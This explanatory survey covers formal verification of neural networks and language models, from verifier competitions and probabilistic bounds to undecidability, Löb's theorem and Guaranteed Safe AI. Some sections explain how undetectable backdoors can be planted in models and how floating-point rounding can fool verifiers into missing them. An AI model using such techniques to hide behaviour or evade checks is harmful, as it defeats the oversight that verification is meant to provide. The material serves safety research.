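The vision transformers have only two or three layers, and they label about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. The property to verify is that a label stays the same when every colour value changes by up to 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. This range still contains about 10^1466 images. Attention makes the bounds loose, and α,β-CROWN could not settle 77 of the 200 instances in 100 seconds each. The proposers had already removed images for which a simple attack found a counterexample or a basic method quickly found a proof, so the remaining instances were harder than average.

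ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, which would be a major advance if correct, but the organisers do not check proofs. They accept a claim that a property holds unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's proposers had removed the images with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT's perfect score needs independent confirmation, especially since it solved only 24.5 percent of the instances with photographs in 100 classes and received penalties on two other benchmarks.

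Larger changes to an image are difficult even for networks trained to be verifiable. One of the 2026 benchmarks comes from six such networks, which its proposer describes as state of the art. The table gives results for three of them on small photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the label.

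| Images | Largest change to each value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 10 classes | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| 200 classes | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Across all six networks, α,β-CROWN left about 5 percent of 60,000 properties undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

Properties with a clear physical meaning can be verified mainly for small networks with few inputs. In the controller benchmark, the verifier must prove that a safety condition keeps holding from every allowed state, not just near a few examples. The tools can do this for systems whose state is two to six numbers.

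### Splitting the work across graphics processors

Developers train large models on many graphics processors at once because a single processor cannot hold the whole model. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two of the methods used in this kind of training to verification and tried them on a pair of processors.

In tensor parallelism, each processor keeps half of every weight matrix and half of the coefficients in the linear bounds. On a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 units, this reduced the peak memory on each processor from 26.8 to 13.5 GB. In deeper networks, the linear bounds also need limits for the ReLUs inside the divided layers. Calculating these limits exactly would require constant communication between the processors, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval bounds instead. This caused the errors of almost 800 mentioned earlier in a six-layer network, where the results were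 still sound but useless for most proofs.

The other method, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the storage of the weights. Each processor collects the missing half of a layer's weights just before calculating that layer and discards that half afterwards. The arithmetic stays the same, so the bounds matched a single processor's down to the last bit. Peak memory fell by 34 to 39 percent on wide networks.

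This saving disappeared once branch and bound began, because the weights no longer took up most of the memory. The verifier must store an adjustable slope for each undecided ReLU in every case it is working on. For a network with 1.5 MB of weights, the slopes took up about 1.5 GB when the verifier worked on 4,096 cases at a time. One of the competition's vision transformers has 0.3 MB of weights, but verifying it took about 1 GB of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes as well. That would let a verifier handle more cases at once, but the number of cases could still grow exponentially.

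### From image classifiers to language models

The language model Mistral Large 4 reportedly has about 1.05 trillion parameters, about 7,600 times as many as VGG-16 and 14 million times as many as the larger vision transformer. The difficulty of verification would increase by more than these ratios.

Words can't be changed slightly the way colour values can. Replacing a word changes the whole list of numbers that represents it, and inserting "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), which analyses classifiers that screen the inputs and outputs of language models, notes that texts therefore lack the convenient neighbourhoods of similar inputs that images have. The number of possible texts is also enormous. OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts.

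Longer inputs make attention more complicated. The vision transformers in the competition cut an image into 4 or 16 patches, so each attention calculation compares at most a few hundred pairs. A text of 1,000 tokens has about half a million pairs. A language model also generates its answer one token at a time, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 runs of the network, and each run depends on the results of all the earlier ones.

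Finally, there is no agreed property to prove for language models. An image classifier should give the same label to two nearly identical photographs. A language model, however, can answer the same question well in many ways, and a slightly different question may need a very different answer. Developers want harmless answers, but nobody has a precise definition of harm.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that exact solvers and bound propagation still work only for small networks, but predicts that individual properties of models with billions of parameters will become verifiable. The competition results so far give this prediction little support, since the winning tool could not settle more than a third of the instances for transformers with at most 76,000 parameters.

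### Changing the words

Researchers have nevertheless proved some properties of networks that process text. Ladner and colleagues cite papers from 2019 onwards on proving that a classifier's answer stays the same when certain words are substituted. If each word in a ten-word sentence has five permitted versions, including the original, there are about 9.8 million possible sentences. A verifier can draw a box around the lists of numbers that represent each word and its synonyms, then propagate all ten boxes through the network. If it finds that the label is the same everywhere in the boxes, this single calculation covers every possible sentence. The boxes also contain points that represent no sentence, so the proof may fail even if the classifier handles every real sentence correctly.

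The text benchmark in the 2026 competition avoids the difficulty of large language networks by leaving its largest network, Sentence-BERT, out of the proof. Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into numbers, and the verifier analyses only a small classifier that receives 30 of them. For example, one classifier recognises when a user asks whether she is talking to a robot. The proposers generated variations of each sentence and took the smallest box containing the corresponding points.

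The winning tool proved that the classifier gives the right answer throughout the box in 418 cases and found a counterexample in the other 662. These results don't show how the complete system treats real sentences, because a counterexample may not correspond to any sentence and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used similar methods on GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Researchers often try to understand such a model by training a simpler network to imitate one of its layers, then working out what the simpler network's active units, or features, represent. One feature might become active for texts about growing bacteria. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym can change most of the strongest features, so a safety auditor relying on them might fail to recognise a dangerous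 request.

They then used a verifier to bound the difference between the imitation's output and the original's for all inputs in a region around the observed values. In an early layer, they proved that the difference was below 1, about as much as the synonyms changed the values in GPT-2 itself. The bounds were much worse in later layers. Looseness does not fully explain this, because attacks also found larger differences there.

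Training the imitation to be verifiable reduced the proven limit by about 90 percent in one layer. Even so, the verifier could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the 20 strongest features under the word changes. The verifier could not carry its bounds through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff constructed a new region at each layer from the values they had observed there. The guarantees therefore apply to each layer separately and do not cover GPT-2's answers.

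GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next token in 21 percent of the tests that replaced one word with a synonym. The robustness property is false for those sentences, so even a perfect verifier would not have helped much. Robustness may also be the wrong property to verify, since even a close synonym can make a different next word more natural.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports guarantees about the attention in GPT-2's second layer. Its method succeeded on 47.9 percent of 480 queries, compared with 0.2 percent for CROWN. The queries came from only five samples and allowed changes of size 0.001, so the result is evidence of a better method, but it does not make GPT-2 a verified language model.

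### Proofs that use an explanation

The proofs for adders and multipliers were short because engineers knew how the circuits worked. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) similarly tried to shorten proofs about trained networks by using explanations of how the networks work. They studied small transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers.

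If K is 4 and each number has 64 possible values, the network has 16.8 million possible inputs. Running it on all of them would prove exactly how often it is right. Suppose we discover that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. For each of the 2,016 possible pairs of a largest number and a smaller one, we can then calculate how much attention the smaller number could receive and how much it could disturb the output. Adding up the worst disturbances gives a lower limit on the network's accuracy without running every input.

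This limit is valid even if the explanation is wrong. But if the explanation leaves out something important, the calculation has to allow for larger disturbances, which lowers the proven accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to judge explanations, since a better explanation should lead to a shorter proof or a tighter limit. It cites later work on the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

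Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a network shortens proofs about it, but their transformers had a single attention layer and lacked the ReLU-like layers of a full language model. The researchers could also do little to shorten the part of the proof about copying numbers to the output.

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors, small departures from the explanation that follow no pattern. Suppose a network has 100 such errors, and each can change the output by up to 0.01. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. A proof has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, which gives a total of 1. In a network with many layers, these worst cases also compound. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical errors, which would be weaker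 than a proof about the worst case.

### Bounding the probability of a bad response

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token and usually samples one according to these probabilities. We can therefore ask how likely a response to a given prompt is to satisfy a property, rather than whether every possible response does. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that calculates guaranteed bounds on this probability.

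BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses. In each step it takes the most probable unfinished response and runs the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens. When a response is complete, a separate program called an oracle decides whether it satisfies the property. At any point

lower limit = total probability of finished responses that satisfy the property

upper limit = 1 − total probability of finished responses that violate it

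Suppose a prompt asks for somebody's private email address, and the property is that the response does not contain it. If BEAVER has found harmless responses with a total probability of 0.5 and violations with a total of 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is unexplored, so the probability of a harmless response lies between 0.5 and 0.8. If a developer considers a prompt risky whenever this probability is below 0.9, BEAVER can stop, because even the upper bound of 0.8 makes this prompt risky.

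Wadhwa and colleagues proved that no order of exploration can resolve every response above a chosen probability with fewer runs of the model than BEAVER's order. They tested BEAVER on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, checking properties related to private data, insecure code and toxic language. It certified prompts as risky up to 7.6 times as often as a method based on random samples.

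BEAVER can handle such large models because it needs only the probabilities they already compute and never analyses their layers. A larger model just makes each run take more compute. Response length is a much greater problem. If the most likely next token always has a probability of 0.9, the most likely response of 100 tokens has a probability of only about 1 in 38,000, so certifying a prompt as safe could require an enormous number of complete responses. Certifying it as risky is often easier, because BEAVER can count a violation before the response is finished if no later token can undo it.

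The guarantee covers one prompt and depends on the oracle, which may be a search for certain words or another neural network. If the oracle misses a cleverly worded threat, BEAVER counts the threat as harmless. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also proposes a way to bound the probability of harmful outputs, focusing on those so rare that ordinary testing would seldom produce them.

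### Proofs and statistical certificates

Randomized smoothing produces robustness certificates for networks of any size, but they are not proofs in the same sense. It adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Write σ for the standard deviation of the noise and p for the probability that a noisy copy receives this label. If p is more than 1/2, a theorem guarantees that the most common label stays the same for every input within the distance

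R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The theorem is exact, but nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so we estimate it from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, we can say with 99.9 percent confidence that p is at least 0.993. With σ at 0.5, R is then about 1.23. Misleading samples can still produce a false certificate, with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. More samples can reduce this risk but not remove it. The certificate applies only to the majority vote over noisy copies, so a developer who deploys the original network without the noise gets no guarantee.

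Wadhwa and colleagues list several statistical certificates for language models. Some use random changes to the tokens or to the numbers that represent them. Others use samples to assess bias, the risks of long conversations or an agent's choice of tools. These certificates usually describe an average over some distribution of inputs, so they offer little protection against an attacker who looks for a rare failure.

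Wadhwa and colleagues also combined BEAVER's bounds for a single prompt, which are not statistical, with sampling. They drew random examples of adversarial instructions that might accompany a request and checked each one with BEAVER. For every model and task they tested, they concluded with 95 percent confidence that at least 42 percent of such instructions made the prompt risky. The figure gives no guarantee for prompts outside the distribution they sampled.

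### When rounding breaks the proof

As noted earlier, verifiers usually ignore the rounding in a real network's calculations. Consider a network that computes

z = ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

for x between 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic z equals x, so a verifier can prove that z is at least 0.5 whenever x is. But near 100 million, the numbers in the common 32-bit floating-point format are 8 apart. The computer rounds x + 100,000,000 back to 100,000,000 and outputs 0 for every x. The proof is valid for the mathematical function but false for the program that runs.

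Two attacks in 2021 showed that rounding errors can invalidate a verifier's results in practice. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues exploited these errors to build networks whose actual robustness was very different from what a leading verifier calculated. They could also use such a network to add a backdoor, a hidden response to a special input, that the verifier missed completely. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard found altered images that an ordinary trained network misclassified, even though a verifier had declared it robust to such alterations.

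For a network from an honest developer, rounding error mostly matters when an output is extremely close to the specified limit, and requiring a small safety margin would remove many of these cases. A network from a stranger is more dangerous because its creator may have chosen the weights to make rounding errors large.

The competition's organisers faced the same problem when they checked counterexamples. In earlier years they accepted a counterexample if it broke the specification within a small tolerance. A tool could therefore receive credit for one that lay slightly outside the allowed inputs, even though another verifier had correctly proved the property. Under the 2026 rule, the input must meet the original limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software.

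If the output clearly breaks the specification, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output breaks it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers do not penalise tools that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise. The standard software also rounds, so a borderline case could give a different result on another computer.

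Deployment can introduce larger differences, because developers often quantise a network, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory and time. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) uses bound propagation to compute an upper limit on how much this changes the outputs. If a verifier has proved that an output of the original network is at least 3, and quantisation changes it by at most 0.5, the quantised network's output is at least 2.5. Without such a limit, the original proof does not apply to the quantised network.

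The verifier can also contain ordinary bugs, and it belongs to the trusted base unless someone can check its result separately. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require every tool to produce a proof of its answer that an independent checker, such as Lean's kernel, could examine.

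## Do theorems about undecidability and self-reference rule out proofs about advanced AI?

Better tools will let verifiers handle larger networks, but some researchers argue that theorems about logic and computation permanently rule out proofs about advanced AI. Most of these theorems show that no single method works for every possible system. That leaves open whether somebody can prove one carefully chosen system safe.

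### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose such a program, H, existed. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to check whether P stops when given its own text. If H outputs "stops", D runs forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. When we give D its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong about D.

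Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, meaning any that some programs have and others lack. One such property is "never reveals the password". Given any program P, we can write a new program that runs P silently and then reveals the password. The new program has the property exactly when P never stops, so a procedure that decided the property for all programs would also solve the halting problem. The theorem applies only to what a program does, so properties of its text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, can still be easy to check.

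In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses undecidability theorems to argue against general guarantees for AI. He cites Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), who showed that no procedure can decide for all sufficiently powerful systems whether an action will cause harm. But he acknowledges that the theorems describe the worst case and do not make every restricted system hard to verify. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) goes further in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, concluding that no system can be both truly general and permanently certifiable as safe.

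### Which AI systems the theorem covers

Rice's theorem relies on unlimited memory. A circuit with n bits of memory has 2^n states, so if it runs for more than 2^n steps without new input, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. We can therefore decide whether it stops by running it for that long. One pass through a trained network always finishes, because it takes a fixed number of operations. Finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete, so the search may take far too long, but the problem is decidable.

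An agent built around a language model is different, because the model runs repeatedly and reads its earlier output. According to *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), a transformer that can write any number of intermediate steps can simulate any program. An agent with a code interpreter can run the program directly. A user could ask it to run a program P and to delete her files when P stops. Predicting whether the agent will delete the files then requires solving the halting problem for P.

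Real computers have finite memory, and Melo and colleagues (2025) propose restricting AI systems to finite designs that always halt. Every question about such systems is decidable in principle. But a terabyte of storage has about 2^(8 trillion) possible states, so in practice the obstacle is state explosion instead of undecidability.

Gumbau Mezquita also objects that the restriction helps only with one finite machine at a time. He relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which shows that no procedure can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. But a developer needs a proof about the machine she is building, or about a family of machines with a regular design. Like Rice's theorem, Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a method that works for all statements. It does not rule out proofs about a particular family, such as the induction that covered adders of every width.

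### Choosing programs that can be verified

Supporters of provably safe AI reply that nobody needs to verify arbitrary programs, because designers can choose programs they know how to verify. The C language can express programs whose behaviour no procedure can decide, yet the seL4 team proved the correctness of a C kernel they had designed with verification in mind. Checking a finished proof is also much easier than the task Rice's theorem rules out, because the check always finishes.

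Suppose a company runs only programs that come with a proof of safety. This rule is sound, but it is incomplete because it rejects some safe programs. Gödel's incompleteness theorem guarantees that such programs exist. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in Lean's axioms and delete all files if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program is harmless, but nobody can prove this from those axioms. The company loses little by refusing to run it. The rule becomes a serious limitation only if many useful programs are safe but have no proof that anybody can find, and Gödel's theorem does not establish how many there are.

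Gumbau Mezquita argues that the difficulty returns when a system rewrites itself, because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary method of self-modification will preserve safety. That is correct, but designers can also choose the method. For example, they could build a system that installs a new version only after a checker has accepted a proof that it preserves safety. He counts this as giving up generality, since the system could never adopt a version without a proof. The system could still become much more capable within that limit.

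He also argues that any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, which would then need its own supervisor. This would be a serious problem if the auditor had to understand the system unaided, but when the system has to supply the proof, the auditor can be a small program like Lean's kernel.

The reply that developers can design a system to be verifiable is much weaker for a trained network, because nobody designs its weights. Developers can still train the network for verifiability or surround it with verified software. No theorem rules out either approach, but current tools can't find the proofs for large models.

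### Decidability results for transformers

Theorists have recently worked out how hard it is to verify transformers in general. They usually study whether any text makes a given transformer answer "yes". Many safety questions have this form, such as whether any prompt makes a model reveal a secret.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proved that this question is undecidable for an idealised kind of transformer that takes texts of any length. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proved the same for a much simpler kind, with only two attention layers and no information about word order.

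Their proof turns equations into transformers. An attention layer that gives every token equal weight computes what share of the text each token makes up. With a second layer, the transformer can compare products of these shares. It can, for instance, accept a text exactly when the number x of one token and the number y of another satisfy

x² = 2y² + 1

The transformer would accept a text with three of the first token and two of the second, since 9 = 2 × 4 + 1. Asking whether it accepts any text is the same as asking whether the equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no procedure can decide this for all polynomial equations.

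These proofs need texts of unlimited length and numbers whose precision grows with the text. A deployed model has a maximum text length and stores its numbers in a fixed format, and either restriction makes the problem decidable. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studied how hard the problem remains for transformers with unique hard attention, in which each attention calculation selects only the token with the highest score.

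| Texts and arithmetic | Does the transformer accept any text? |
|---|---|
| Any length, growing precision | Undecidable |
| Any length, fixed precision | Decidable, but at least as hard as any problem in NEXPTIME (roughly, problems whose solutions may be exponentially long) |
| Any length, unique hard attention | EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require exponential memory |
| At most n tokens, for a moderate n | NP-complete |

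Bergsträßer and colleagues constructed transformers whose size grows only polynomially with a number n, but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^n) tokens. For n = 10 that is about 10^308 tokens, too many to write down and more than any real model's length limit allows. Real models also use softmax instead of unique hard attention, although *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) notes that their attention often concentrates on very few positions.

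The last row of the table is the most relevant to deployed models. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) examines in more detail whether any prompt up to a given length makes a model leak protected information. If the model always gives the same response to a prompt, proving that no such prompt exists is co-NP-complete. If the model chooses tokens at random and the leak probability must stay below an exact limit, the problem can be even harder.

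They also found a kind of transformer that can be verified in polynomial time. Its early layers look only at a few neighbouring tokens, and a single attention calculation at the end covers the whole text. Verification becomes co-NP-complete again if two layers each cover the whole text. Today's language models have dozens of such layers, so the result is a proof of concept for designing verifiable models, not a way to verify existing ones.

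Feng and Stiller also measured how often random testing misses leaks. They planted secrets in models and recorded the responses to every prompt in a set of 4,096. In 30 cases at least one prompt revealed the secret, but a tester who tried 256 random prompts would have missed every leak in about 41 percent of those cases. Running the prompts in batches instead of one at a time changed the verdict in one of 48 cases, so even a complete check applies only to the way the model was run.

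### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A different kind of theorem concerns dishonest developers. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The company adds a backdoor that lets it get any rejected application approved by changing a few details very slightly. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish this network from one trained honestly.

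The theorem has two versions. In the black-box version, the bank can only submit applications and look at the decisions. The company can build the backdoor from a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature but anybody can check one. The network might treat the last few digits of an application as a signature and approve the loan whenever the signature is valid. A tester without the key has practically no chance of producing a valid signature, so she almost certainly won't trigger the backdoor. This method works with any type of model. But TechTalks' *Machine learning has a backdoor problem* (2022) points out that an engineer who examined the network's structure could see the added signature check.

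*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes the white-box version, in which the bank also sees every weight and all the training data. The company uses a network whose first weights are supposed to be random numbers, and draws them from a slightly different distribution that depends on a secret direction. Small changes to an application along this direction alter the decision. Detecting the difference in distribution would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

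The white-box version is much narrower. It covers only single-layer networks with weights drawn from a known random distribution, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains. Researchers later extended it to deeper networks and language models with a technique for hiding how a program works, but this technique is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that in this extension, the models without backdoors used for comparison must also contain hidden programs of the same kind, so the result has little bearing on ordinary models.

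The 2026 paper on statistical undetectability claims that a network can contain a backdoor that no test can detect, even with unlimited computation. An unlimited search could try every small change to every input and find the weaknesses the backdoor uses. For the backdoor to stay undetected, honest networks must have nearly the same weaknesses, and the dishonest developer's advantage must be knowing where they are.

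No network with one of these backdoors can be soundly proved robust, because the small change that alters its decision is a counterexample. The theorem does rule out a fast verifier that reliably proves honest networks of this kind robust. If one existed, the bank could use it to test for backdoors and become suspicious whenever it failed to find a proof.

The bank could therefore refuse any network without a proof and leave it to the company to train one that can be verified. The bank could also use randomized smoothing. Even if the network has a backdoor, a certificate for an application limits how much small changes to that application can affect the majority vote.

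The bank could also rely on evidence recorded during training. In the white-box version, it sees the finished weights but not how the company chose its random numbers. The bank could require the company to take these numbers from a public source and record each step of training, so that an auditor could repeat some of the steps. A secretly altered distribution of random numbers would then produce the wrong weights. The theorem compares only finished networks and their training data, so it doesn't rule out such a check. But the check would not reveal a backdoor that came from the training data.

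### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Suppose an AI agent takes an action only if it can prove in a formal system T that the action is safe. The agent is deciding whether to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) describe why the agent cannot use the obvious argument to approve the successor. That argument goes as follows.

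1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes is safe.

The agent can establish the first line by examining the successor's code. The second line is the obstacle. Write □P for "T proves P", and let P be the statement that a particular action is safe. The agent needs to prove □P → P, which means "if T proves P, then P is true", for every action the successor might take. Löb's theorem applies to any such system that includes basic arithmetic:

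if T proves □P → P, then T proves P

T can therefore prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. The agent would have to prove in advance that each of its successor's possible actions is safe, but the point of building a more capable successor is that it will find actions and proofs the agent cannot foresee.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence L that is equivalent to □L → P, or "if T proves L, then P is true". Suppose T proves □P → P.

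1. If T proves L, it also proves □L → P, because the two are equivalent. It can also confirm that it has proved L, which gives □L. Together these yield P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P.
2. Combining this with □P → P gives □L → P.
3. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
4. T can confirm that it has proved L, which gives □L, and step 2 then gives P.

If T could vouch for all its proofs, it could therefore prove anything, including 0 = 1.

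One way round the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker system. Let T1 be T0 with the added assumption that everything T0 proves is true, let T2 add the same assumption about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T10 can approve a successor that uses T9, but after ten generations the agent uses T0 and can't approve a successor this way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also discuss replacing the number with an unspecified constant K. All generations can then follow the same rules, and each trusts its successor's conclusions with K − 1 in place of K, but it is hard to say what K stands for in the real world.

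Another approach replaces certainty with probability. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, Christiano and colleagues (2013) proved that a system exists whose beliefs about its own probabilities are correct up to an arbitrarily small error, but they did not provide a practical way to compute its beliefs.

It is simpler for an engineer to avoid relying on the successor's proofs. For example, if the successor must send no more than 100 emails an hour, the agent can prove that this limit holds from the code that sends them. That proof doesn't depend on whether the successor's own proofs are sound, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

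If the requirement is too complicated for that, the designers can put a fixed checker between the system and the world. Every generation must submit a proof in T0 before it acts, and no generation may replace the checker. An agent that uses T1 can then approve any number of successors, because it needs to trust only T0. The successors can become much better at finding proofs, but they can never strengthen the checker's logic. Lean users already accept a similar arrangement. Lean cannot prove its own axioms consistent unless they are inconsistent, so its users assume their consistency as part of the trusted base.

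### Safety, trust and AGI

In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) use self-reference to argue that no AI system can have three desirable properties at once. They define the properties as follows.

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know".
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an AGI (artificial general intelligence) if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

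Suppose an AI system A judges whether programs always stop. For simplicity, assume that A always gives an answer and doesn't use random choices. Now consider this program, G:

```
if A answers "G always stops":
    run forever
else:
    stop
```

If A answers that G always stops, G runs forever and A has made a false claim. If A is safe, it cannot give this answer, so G stops. People who trust A can follow this argument and conclude that G stops, but A can never give that answer. A is therefore not an AGI by the third definition.

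The proof is correct, and Panigrahy and Sharan extend it to systems that use random choices or may never answer. They also show that the problem remains under a time limit. For any number of steps, there is a program that people can easily prove will not stop within that many steps, but a safe and trusted system needs almost as many steps to reach the same conclusion. Even if the system's stated probabilities only have to be within 0.25 of the true ones, there is still a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 0.99 but for which the system always answers "don't know".

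However, the definition of AGI favours the humans in this comparison. They can assume that A is safe, and A could do the same if it were allowed to answer "if I am safe, then G stops", which is true and is all that the humans have proved. We could also write a program that runs forever if a particular mathematician says that it stops. She could never correctly say that it stops, even if everybody else could see that it does. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that human reasoning also has limits, and they do not claim that humans are superior overall.

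A second AI system could also solve the problem that A cannot. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that the second system would fail on a similar program written about it, but such failures need not affect its other work. They speculate that this kind of self-reference could arise when AI systems have general-purpose capabilities. For example, somebody might ask a system to predict the outcome of a plan in which copies of that system will act on the prediction. If the copies' actions would make any definite prediction false, "don't know" is the right answer.

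A practical guarantee doesn't need their definitions of safety or AGI. A system that never makes a false claim could still give a terrorist accurate instructions for making a poison, while an error-prone system could be harmless if verified software limited what it could do. An engineer might want to prove that an agent in a chemical plant never raises the pressure in a tank above a certain value. The proof would need a correct model of the tank and its valves, but it would not matter whether the agent could tell that G stops.

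## Can a proof cover what an AI system does in the open world?

Most of the proofs described so far show which outputs a circuit, program or network can produce. People who rely on an AI agent also need to know the effects of those outputs, such as whether a tank bursts or a patient recovers. A proof about these effects needs a world model, a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. An engineer can write a good world model for a tank of gas in a few lines, but nobody has written a good one for the human body or the world economy.

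### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the best-known plan for such proofs. It combines a world model with a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which shows that the AI system meets the specification if the world model is right. The result is a claim of this form:

for every world model m in M: P(the system breaks the specification, according to m) ≤ ε

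Here M is the set of world models the designers consider possible, and ε is the largest risk society is willing to accept. If ε is zero, the verifier has to supply an ordinary proof.

In the formal definition, a world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and what the AI system will observe. It returns a set because nobody can assign exact probabilities to some events, such as what a bystander will do. The verifier then has to check the worst case in the set.

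Suppose an AI system controls the pressure p in a tank. Every minute it chooses a change a between −5 and 5 units, and the world model is

new p = p + a + w

where w is a disturbance between −2 and 2. The specification is that p never exceeds 100. We put a small program between the AI system and the valves. It allows an action only if p + a + 2 is at most 100, and otherwise it lowers the pressure by 5. If p is at most 100 now, an allowed action leaves it at 100 or less, and the substitute leaves it at 97 or less. By induction, the pressure never exceeds 100 as long as it starts there.

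The proof does not involve the AI system's weights, so it holds for a network of any size. Dalrymple and colleagues also leave open how developers build the system, because the verifier must approve each output before it reaches the world.

We can also allow for rare events. If the disturbance has at most a 10^-9 chance of exceeding 2 in any given minute, the chance that it does so within 1,000 minutes is at most 1,000 × 10^-9, so ε is 10^-6.

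Few systems are as simple as the tank, so Dalrymple and colleagues grade possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No measurable guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Verdicts of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against models that people have made | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI system | A standard set of tests |
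| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Formal logic, with neural networks standing in for some human concepts | Automated attacks guided by the system's responses |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal parts written by AI and audited by people | Automated attacks that also use the system's internal states |
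| 6 | | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties | Tests that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Eventual full coverage, with the likeliest failures tested early |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered at any time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

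Levels aren't comparable across columns. The tank's specification is at level 3 and its proof is at level 10. For strong guarantees, Dalrymple and colleagues require a verifier at level 8 or above.

Their examples vary widely in difficulty. For translating a program from C into Rust, the world model only has to describe the program's permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. For approving plans to stabilise the climate, it has to describe how the climate and ecosystems would respond to interventions that nobody has tried.

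### Provably safe systems

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made the even more ambitious proposal to build mathematical proof into software, hardware and institutions. They argue that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence.

- Proof-carrying code is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets certain specifications.
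- Provably compliant hardware meets a formal specification too. For example, a graphics processor could refuse to run any program that lacks a proof.
- A provable contract is secure hardware that checks an action against formal rules before a device carries it out.
- A provable meta-contract controls how people may create or change other contracts, for instance by requiring a vote.
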